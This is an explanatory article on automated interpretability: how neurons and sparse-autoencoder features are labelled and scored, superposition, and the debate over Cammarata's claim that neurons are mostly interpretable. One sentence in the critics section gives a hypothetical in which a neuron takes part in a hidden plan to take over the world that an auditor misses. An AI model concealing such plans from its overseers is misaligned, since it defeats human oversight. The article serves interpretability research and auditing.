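A person who labels a neuron by hand collects exemplars, thinks of a description, tests it on new inputs and revises it if the test fails. Ordinary software already did most of the collecting. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers found ways to automate the other three steps.

### Matching neurons to a list

The first automatic methods chose a label from a list instead of composing one. Bau and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used a collection of images in which people had outlined examples of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wood and the colour red. For each neuron, they marked the regions where it was most active (*A*) and compared them with the outlined regions for each concept (*C*):

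$$\text{score} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

If *A* covers 100 pixels, the lamps cover 80, and the two overlap on 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The neuron's label was the concept with the highest score, as long as that score was above 0.04.

To add a concept to this list, someone had to outline it in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, avoided that work by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well text matches an image. The method runs unlabelled images through the classifier and picks the word whose CLIP scores across those images most closely follow the neuron's activations. The list could now contain thousands of ordinary English words, but the method still could not produce a label that wasn't on it. MILAN needed no list, but it first had to learn from 60,000 human descriptions.

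### Explain, simulate, compare

By 2023, GPT-4 could write labels without any such training. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used it to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL and to test the labels. Most later methods adapt their procedure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*.

The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. They gave such passages to the explainer as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for a short description. One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

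A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and some text, but not the activations, and predicted the activation at every token. It gave a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the prediction was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the simulator gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3, the prediction is 6.8.

The **simulation score** is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$ over all the tokens:

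$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds to scheduled transport, and the test passages are "the ferry left", "the train waited" and "the cat slept". The table gives the neuron's real activations, the simulator's predictions from each of three possible labels, and the resulting scores.

| | ferry | train | cat | Other six tokens | Score on first two passages | Score on all three |
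|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | | |
| "ferries" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| "scheduled transport" | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "nouns" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

For "ferries" on the first two passages, the average real activation is 14/6 and the average prediction is 10/6. The numerator is 56.7 and the denominator is 74.9, so the score is 0.76. That is fairly high for a label that doesn't cover the train at all. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so predicting 5 and 5 for "scheduled transport" would have given the same score as 9 and 9.

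A label that is too broad, such as "nouns", does as well as the right label until the test includes a noun to which the neuron doesn't respond. A test therefore needs more than passages that strongly activate the neuron. Random passages alone don't work well either, because most neurons activate too rarely for a random sample to be representative. OpenAI's researchers also reported scores on a mixture of the two, which they called top-and-random scoring.

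They had a more demanding test as well, which measures whether the predictions could stand in for the neuron inside the model. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities moved from their normal values. If *D* is the average distance, then

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

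The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than holding the neuron at its average activation. This test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Because a label could help GPT-4 predict activations while meaning little to a human reader, they also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

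Most scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Transluce. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. Its researchers also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to understand. The contractors they hired for comparison wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident.

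OpenAI's researchers raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then having it revise the label in light of the neuron's activations on them. Using a larger explainer also raised the scores, although the gains came slowly. Scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" got its largest improvement by labelling directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. GPT-4 labelled a random direction and simulated its activations from the label. The direction was then adjusted to fit the simulation better, and both steps were repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the explainer was only part of the reason neurons scored low. However, a high score is less surprising for these directions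 than for a neuron, because the procedure moves them towards their labels.

Another method from 2023, SASC (summarize and score), tests a label without a simulator. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is how much more strongly those texts activate the part than unrelated text does, measured in standard deviations. Singh, Hsu and colleagues tried SASC on artificial parts whose correct labels they knew. It recovered 88% of the labels, but about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could draw examples from.

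### Labelling features by the million

A simulator has to read the label, some instructions and a whole list of tokens for every test passage. That was affordable for GPT-2's neurons, but researchers were soon using SAEs to produce dictionaries with millions of features. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

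*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the mature version of this method. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with markers showing where the feature was active. Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features. The passages are too short for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and the researchers left those features for later work.

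Most of the savings came from the tests. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label is useful mainly for predicting whether the feature will be active. For a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Neither error has much to do with how strongly the feature activates, so a test can use yes-or-no questions instead of requiring a number for every token.

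In **detection**, a language model is given the label and a mixture of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the researchers recommend using both.

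Two other tests are less direct. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label is closer to the passages that activate the feature than to those that don't. Surprisal scoring checks whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the label.

People rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The table shows how closely each test's scores agree with their ratings, measured by rank correlation. The costs are for 100 test passages per feature, with Llama 70B as the judge for every test except embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

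| Test | Cost per million features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $500 | 0.32 |
| Detection | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |

Surprisal scoring had a correlation of 0.34. Simulation costs more when the provider of the judge model doesn't reveal the probabilities the model gives to tokens in the prompt, because the model then has to write out its predictions one at a time. Fuzzing agreed with people at least as well as simulation did and cost less than a fifth as much. But even the detection test costs about 30 times as much as writing the label, so most of the budget for labelling a large dictionary goes on checking the labels.

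Tests that take little compute also made it practical to compare ways of writing labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest exemplars were concise and specific but did not fit the weaker activations. Taking equal numbers of exemplars from every level of activation sometimes gave labels too broad to mean anything. They chose a random sample of all the passages that activated the feature.

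Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than Llama's, and both scored similarly to human labels. The human comparison in EleutherAI's original post covered only 35 features, all labelled by Gonçalo Paulo himself, but it showed no such gap as the clear one OpenAI had found between GPT-4 and people a year earlier. This may be partly because the labels were for SAE features, which scored much higher than neurons in these tests.

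Some features have no simple pattern in their exemplars. EleutherAI ran its pipeline on the features that SHIFT's human judge had reviewed, and one of them activated on assorted prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Llama found nothing in common among the preceding words, but it also had a list of the tokens that the feature promotes. The list included "her", "she" and "herself", so Llama revised its label to mention female pronouns.

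For features like this, Paulo and colleagues added a fifth test, intervention scoring. The subject model continues a prompt *x* twice, once normally to give the text *g* and once with the feature amplified to give the text *i*. The score is how much more probable the label *z* seems to a judge model after reading the second text:

$$S = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

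If the label has a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.005 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. One such feature made Gemma write words related to reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it.

### A model trained to write labels

EleutherAI used general-purpose models, but in October 2024 Transluce trained models specifically to write and test labels for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues began by observing that an explainer given the same neuron several times, with slightly different exemplars and instructions, will often write one good label among several poor ones.

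One neuron in the last layer activated on "BE ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian word "stabilito" and a Russian word beginning with "наб". Of five candidate labels, the one describing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored highest, at 0.86. A label about capital letters scored 0.28, and "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08. A person might well have made the mistake about stability too, but the simulator's scores were enough to reject that label without anyone rereading the exemplars.

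Choosing among many candidate labels requires a simulator that takes little compute, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a label. They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each pole of 2,000 neurons, kept the best label for each pole, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce labels like those. With 50 attempts, the trained version scored as well as the original would have with about 150. For the final collection, the trained version wrote 25 labels per pole, and the researchers used the simulator to pick one.

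This cost $15,951 for writing and $5,174 for simulation, or 4.6 cents per neuron. That is far more than EleutherAI's 0.02 cents per label, but it covers writing and scoring 50 attempts for each neuron.

Transluce also compared its labels with a person's. Four experts each labelled a few neurons, and the one with the best scores, one of the researchers, then labelled 100. The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could check labels against the simulator and revise them. Labelling the 100 neurons took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

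The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55, and the automatic label was better for 75 of the 100 neurons. But the automatic method had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three, and the simulator had learned from labels in the explainer's style. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so the automatic labels still scored higher, but by less. These results show that the trained explainer writes labels that are better for predicting activations with a language model, but nobody asked human readers which labels they found more useful.

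### Labels without an explainer

All these methods rely on suitable exemplars and on one language model to describe another. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that needs neither for some features because it derives their labels from the network's weights. It works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs and are used to build attribution graphs.

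If *e* is the direction that activates a transcoder feature, WeightLens scores each token *t* by comparing *e* with $E_t$, the fixed vector with which the token enters the model. It measures connections from earlier features in the same way as those between neurons, using the vector *d* that each earlier feature adds:

$$\text{score of token } t = E_t \cdot e \qquad\qquad \text{strength of connection} = d \cdot e$$

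It keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. It also finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections and adds the tokens from their labels. Then it runs each candidate token through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature. Simple software merges forms of the same word, and the remaining list of words is the label.

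The final check matters because many strong connections are noise. The check also limits the method to features that respond to a word regardless of context. WeightLens found a label for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Coverage in Gemma and Llama was lowest in the middle layers, where most features depend on context.

Where WeightLens did find labels, they were about as good as those from exemplars. Another language model could more easily use them to write text that activated the feature, but the feature was also more likely to activate on text that its label did not cover. When WeightLens failed to label a feature, labels from exemplars tended to be poor too, so it succeeds mostly on the easier features.

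For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues returned to an explainer but gave it better evidence. Their second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier words the attention heads used to activate the feature and hides the rest of the passage. One feature in Gemma activated on nouns with no obvious theme. Hiding the irrelevant words showed that each noun referred to something the text had already mentioned, or followed a word such as "the", "this" or "former". CircuitLens also groups passages by the parts that activated the feature, so the explainer can describe each group separately. In layer 7 of Gemma, the average feature had 4.5 groups.

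### Testing and revising

In the methods described so far, the explainer works only with the evidence it is given. A person who suspects that the label "ferries" is wrong can write a sentence about a train and see whether the part responds. MAIA, a system that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, let a language model run this kind of test on image models.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA receives a question, such as what a neuron responds to, and a set of tools. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. It writes a small program that uses these tools, then uses the resulting activations to choose its next test. If the most activating images all show dogs on grass, for example, it could replace the grass with sand to find out which of the two the neuron responds to.

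The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to labels from people who had used the same tools. The researchers also used MAIA on a dog breed classifier to find neurons that recognised a breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier trained on only those neurons did better on the test images than one trained on all the neurons.

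*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent tests and revises labels for a language model's features. The system starts with one or more candidate labels for a feature. For each, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. It looks at where the best labels did badly, proposes new ones and repeats the process. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

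To measure the benefit, they compared the ordinary one-shot label with labels revised up to four times, all written by the same language model.

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's results are weak evidence for their conclusion that revision consistently beats one-shot labelling. With one original label and four revised ones, a random pick would be a revised label 80% of the time. Gemini's and Claude's results are about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's original label won nearly twice as often as chance would predict. If the agent sometimes stopped before the fourth round, the 80% figure would be a little lower, but not by enough to make the gains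 impressive. A fairer comparison would let the one-shot method write five labels and keep the best, especially since Transluce found that extra attempts help even without experiments.

Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology, but prompts written to match it activated the feature no more than the controls did. The revised labels all mentioned informal French, and prompts matching the best one activated the feature much more strongly than the controls did. The explainer had originally described the topic of the exemplars but not their language.

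Revision can also make labels worse. For another feature, the two best candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and a one-shot label about medical research. Every revised label ranked below both, and one combined pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word endings. However, the agent did flag this feature as polysemantic.

The experiments take 13 calls to a language model for each feature instead of one, and cost about 34 times as much. With GPT-4o mini, this is still 0.6 cents per feature. At that price, labelling the 30 million features in Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $180,000, compared with $6,000 for one-shot labels. With GPT-5.4 running the agent, the estimated cost rises to 12.4 cents per feature, or about $3.7 million in total. An agent therefore makes more sense for a few features of particular interest than for a whole dictionary.

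The same system can look for those features itself. Given groups of prompts, it finds parts that are more active on one group than on the others. In a small model trained on Python code, other researchers had spent about a day identifying by hand four neurons that close quotation marks. The system found two of them in under two minutes. It missed a third because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes, and the prompts for each were in separate groups.

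### What people still do

The exemplars depend on which text is run through the model, and a poor choice can leave a part without any. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and found that about 15% of the features in its larger dictionaries never activated. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. Transluce was labelling the neurons of a chatbot, so it mixed web pages with chatbot conversations. Web pages alone could have missed neurons that matter only in conversation.

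People also write the explainer's instructions, and their wording can change the label considerably. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 described the same neuron as responding to "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement", to conversational idioms, or to verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions, depending on the prompt. The first label got a rating of 4.8 and the second 2.6. For another neuron, four prompts led to labels about the letters "amy", while a fifth produced "adjectives related to texture".

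It is hard to guess which instructions will work. Choi and colleagues got better labels when they marked the active tokens than when they listed every activation, as OpenAI had done. They also found that one worked example in the prompt was better than several, and that asking the model to reason step by step lowered the labels' scores. EleutherAI had also found that step-by-step reasoning led to vague labels. These findings come from 2024 models, and newer explainers may need different instructions.

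General instructions can also fail on an unusual subject model. When Neuronpedia added a model trained only on Python code, the existing explainers kept producing labels like "snippets of code", which were useless because they were true of every part. The site's developers had to write a new explainer that distinguishes one piece of Python from another.

Unusual cases are still difficult to automate. An agent can report that a feature has two competing labels, but a person may have to decide whether the feature has two meanings or whether both labels miss a single subtler one. Automatic tests are also still checked against human judgement. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of neuron labels, Oikarinen (2026) had three crowd workers judge 180 inputs per neuron, and the expected error in the resulting correlations was still 20% to 25%.

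## Which parts to label

No explainer can write a good short label for a part that has no short description. Whether a short description exists depends partly on where researchers draw the part's boundaries. In the earlier case of two neurons that represent two concepts, suppose both activations go up for ferries, while one goes up and the other goes down for jam recipes. An accurate label for either neuron would have to mention both concepts. But the sum of the two activations responds only to ferries, and the difference between them responds only to jam recipes. These combinations have short, accurate labels, and together they hold the same information as the two neurons.

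The drawback is that someone has to find the combinations before labelling them, unlike neurons, and any mistake in finding them carries over to the labels. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how networks store concepts.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Superposition would make the right combinations much harder to find, because there would be more concepts than neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. In a symmetrical version, each concept gets a direction 72° from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon:

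| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| key | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| river | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network can multiply the two activations by that concept's numbers and add the results. When only "dog" is present, the check gives 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and river, and −0.81 for heart and key, so only dog exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

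The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The check then gives 0.62 for apple and only 0.19 each for dog and heart, so the network detects an apple that isn't there and misses the dog and the heart.

This seldom matters if concepts are rare. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.1% of inputs. If each is present in 30%, that figure rises to 47%. Most of the concepts a language model represents are absent from any given sentence, so the model could gain a lot of capacity while making only occasional errors.

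The neurons in this example would be hard to label. The first activates strongly for dogs, weakly for apples and rivers, and negatively for hearts and keys. A label listing all five would be accurate, but it would not show that the network can distinguish them by using both neurons together.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues on how to tell whether their toy models of superposition are useful. Their best test was whether the models' predictions matched what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. A better explanation of those neurons could therefore weaken the case for superposition.

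Curve detectors in InceptionV1 also suggest that not every concept has its own neuron. The detectors that researchers had found by hand left some orientations uncovered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find detectors that filled gaps in the set, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is meant to recover the concepts' directions from the activations alone. Given an activation vector *v*, it computes the coefficients and their sum like this:

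$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i \cdot v + c_i) \qquad\qquad \hat v = f_1e_1 + f_2e_2 + \dots$$

The learned values $r_i$ and $c_i$ determine when feature *i* activates, and each direction $e_i$ has length 1. Training adjusts all of these over a very large number of activation vectors to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many features are used at once. The researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ.

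In the pentagon, an SAE could describe "apple" with the two neurons' own directions, using coefficients of 0.31 and 0.95. The penalty would be proportional to their sum, 1.26. A direction pointing straight at "apple" would need only a single coefficient of 1, so training favours that direction without the researcher having to define "apple".

But the penalty also introduces errors. Consider one feature whose true activation is *a*, with no others active. The loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and its minimum is at

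$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.4, the SAE reports an activation of 2 as 1.8 and ignores anything below 0.2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of penalising their sum, but they still discard whatever does not make the cut.

Concepts that are too weak or too rare for the dictionary to capture remain in the reconstruction error. Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

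The penalty can also make one feature **absorb** another. Suppose a network has a direction *b* for boats and a perpendicular direction *c* for whatever distinguishes ferries from other boats. A ferry then produces *b* + *c*. If the dictionary contains *b* and *c*, the two coefficients for a ferry add up to 2. If it instead contains *b* and the direction halfway between *b* and *c*, one coefficient of about 1.41 is enough.

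Both dictionaries reconstruct the ferry perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. The second also has a "boats" feature that does not activate on ferries. Someone who read the feature's exemplars would see sailing boats, trawlers and canoes, and would have no reason to suspect that ferries were missing. If they then switched the feature off to remove boats from the model's calculations, ferries would still be included in them.

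A larger dictionary can **split** "boats" into separate features for sailing boats, cargo ships and so on. Each might be easy to label, and the finer labels would be better for some purposes. However, they would no longer show that the network treats all these vessels as boats, and the labeller would have many more parts to label.

Nor does the loss indicate where splitting should stop. The length of a sum of vectors cannot exceed the sum of their lengths, so for any exact reconstruction

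$$f_1 + f_2 + \dots \;\ge\; \lVert f_1e_1 + f_2e_2 + \dots \rVert = \lVert v \rVert$$

The two sides are equal when a single direction represents the whole activation vector. If there were no limit on its size, the dictionary with the lowest training loss could therefore have a separate direction for every activation vector in the training data. It would then be a record of that data and useless for labelling. Researchers have to choose the dictionary size, and two reasonable choices can give different inventories of the same network.

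Some concepts may not correspond to separate directions. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reviews studies in which the days of the week lie on a loop and the years of history on a smooth curve. An SAE has to cover such a curve with separate directions. A small dictionary might have a direction for each century and a large dictionary a direction for each year, so the number of directions depends on the size of the dictionary rather than on the network.

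One alternative is to treat a group of dimensions, or subspace, as a single part. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes this approach in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In a vision model, "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with rabbit ears in one region and rabbit faces in another. One label can name the whole subspace, but explaining what each region means would take more labels or a map.

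SAE features are still useful despite these defects, and much of the best labelling work has relied on them. But readable exemplars are not enough to show that a dictionary matches the network, because SAEs trained on random networks can also produce readable features.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Most of this would be unnecessary if neurons were already good parts to label, as Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Goodfire published the essay on 15 October 2026, and Cammarata describes it as an informal working hypothesis. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of *Zoom In* and a founder of OpenAI's labelling project.

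The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Zvi quotes Cammarata as saying that he had seen its example images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. Cammarata decided that the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

This label makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

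The label "V shapes" may still be too broad. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The pairing therefore no longer looks arbitrary, but if the neuron responds more to a cat's face than to a plain V of the same size, a good label would have to mention both the shape and the objects.

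The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In* suggested that the network was storing the car in a combination that later neurons could read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination and that nobody, as far as he knows, has published a second circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of two examples. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. If the original neurons were mixed because the network had run out of room, these changes should not have helped so much.

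Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks stood for coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

The results weaken the case for superposition in late layers of InceptionV1, where Cammarata thinks the architecture caused the trouble. They do less to explain the missing curve detectors, which were in its early layers. InceptionV1 is also an image classifier, so the results may not apply to language models.

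### Recursive generalisation

For most of the neurons that still seem polysemantic, Cammarata proposes a process he calls **recursive generalisation**, in which a neuron first learns one thing during training and then branches out to related things. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Under superposition, a network assigns concepts to the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings doesn't help predict the others. Under recursive generalisation, each new meaning is close to an earlier one, and a researcher could trace these connections by examining copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

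Sometimes the connection between the inputs that activate a neuron is hidden in the text itself. Zvi relates that Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses encoded in base64 and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both. A labeller who had not decoded and translated the text would have reported three unrelated meanings.

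Cammarata therefore suspects that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they have missed what the things it responds to have in common. This is a useful warning, but someone who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. The V shape is convincing because it correctly predicts responses to foxes and pool tables, and other unifying labels should pass similar tests.

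Even if recursive generalisation explains why several meanings share a neuron, the neuron may not have a short label. Nobody could predict from "iy" that the neuron would respond to "do it yourself", so an accurate description would have to list the branches. Other neurons need long labels even for a single meaning. Cammarata describes one as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative.

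### From 1.7% to 90%

Three figures have featured heavily in discussion of the essay:

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | neurons interpretable by the "most generous measure" of 2023 |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles with one main job |

Cammarata gives the first and last of these, and the 70% comes from Hindustan Times. He estimates that a further 7% (approximately) of neuron poles in Qwen, an open model from 2025, have two related jobs, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

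The 1.7%, or about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons, is most likely the share whose labels scored above a cut-off on the simulation score. About 1,000 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more, so a somewhat lower cut-off would explain the larger number. If so, the 1.7% measures how often GPT-4's label predicted a neuron's activations, and a neuron with one clear meaning would have failed if GPT-4 had described it badly.

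The 70% and 90% figures instead measure how often the investigators could find one main meaning. A neuron can pass this test even if its label predicts the activations poorly, because the label may leave out smaller meanings or how strongly the neuron fires. Zvi also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, so the difference between them must come from better tools, a different standard, or both, rather than from changes in how companies build models. Chance explains little of it, because with 500 neurons the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points either way.

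The unit being labelled also differs between GPT-2 XL and Qwen. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would have two different jobs, one at each pole. Labelling the poles separately is sensible, but it makes each part simpler than a whole neuron.

Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the percentage depends on the depth of the layer, on how many weak activations count, and on what qualifies as "one thing". One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge could say that each of these neurons has several meanings.

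His estimate is also higher under some definitions. When he considers only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, although the samples are small. He says he included an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, and that people should treat it as a broad indication.

### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The caveats about the 90% figure largely amount to an admission that another judge could reach a different number.

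Nanda also worries that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the number. In the example Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The auditor would miss the plan even though the label "pointed objects" was correct.

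Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he thinks a Goodfire researcher's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier.

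Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because "understand" can mean either recognising a neuron's main subject or explaining how the network uses it. A researcher can recognise the main subject of most neurons and still be unable to explain how the network uses them to write a proof or determine its reply to a user. Explaining their use takes far more work.

Cammarata expects that work to get easier as it goes on. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, like a solved clue in a crossword. He thinks it might even be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out the neurons behind a vague concept such as deception. But he calls it highly speculative that this could be most of what interpretability needs, and neither the Qwen audit nor the new InceptionV1 results test that idea.

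### Grouping a neuron's activations by circuit

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks on each token. Goodfire published the paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, on 10 November.

To test whether weak activations matter, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert networks on each pass through the model. The model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top 3% or bottom 3% of their range of values.

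A label that only has to cover those activations can be much shorter. This is a better reason to set weak activations aside than the fact that they are hard to explain. Still, the 2.9% is an average over a large amount of text, so the effect could be much bigger on a rare kind of prompt, which may be the kind an auditor cares about.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for a less subjective way to count a neuron's meanings. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and how it affected later neurons. They grouped activations with similar connections into **modes**. Activations on two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if their causes and effects within the network are similar.

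Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. For example, one neuron that is mainly about Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

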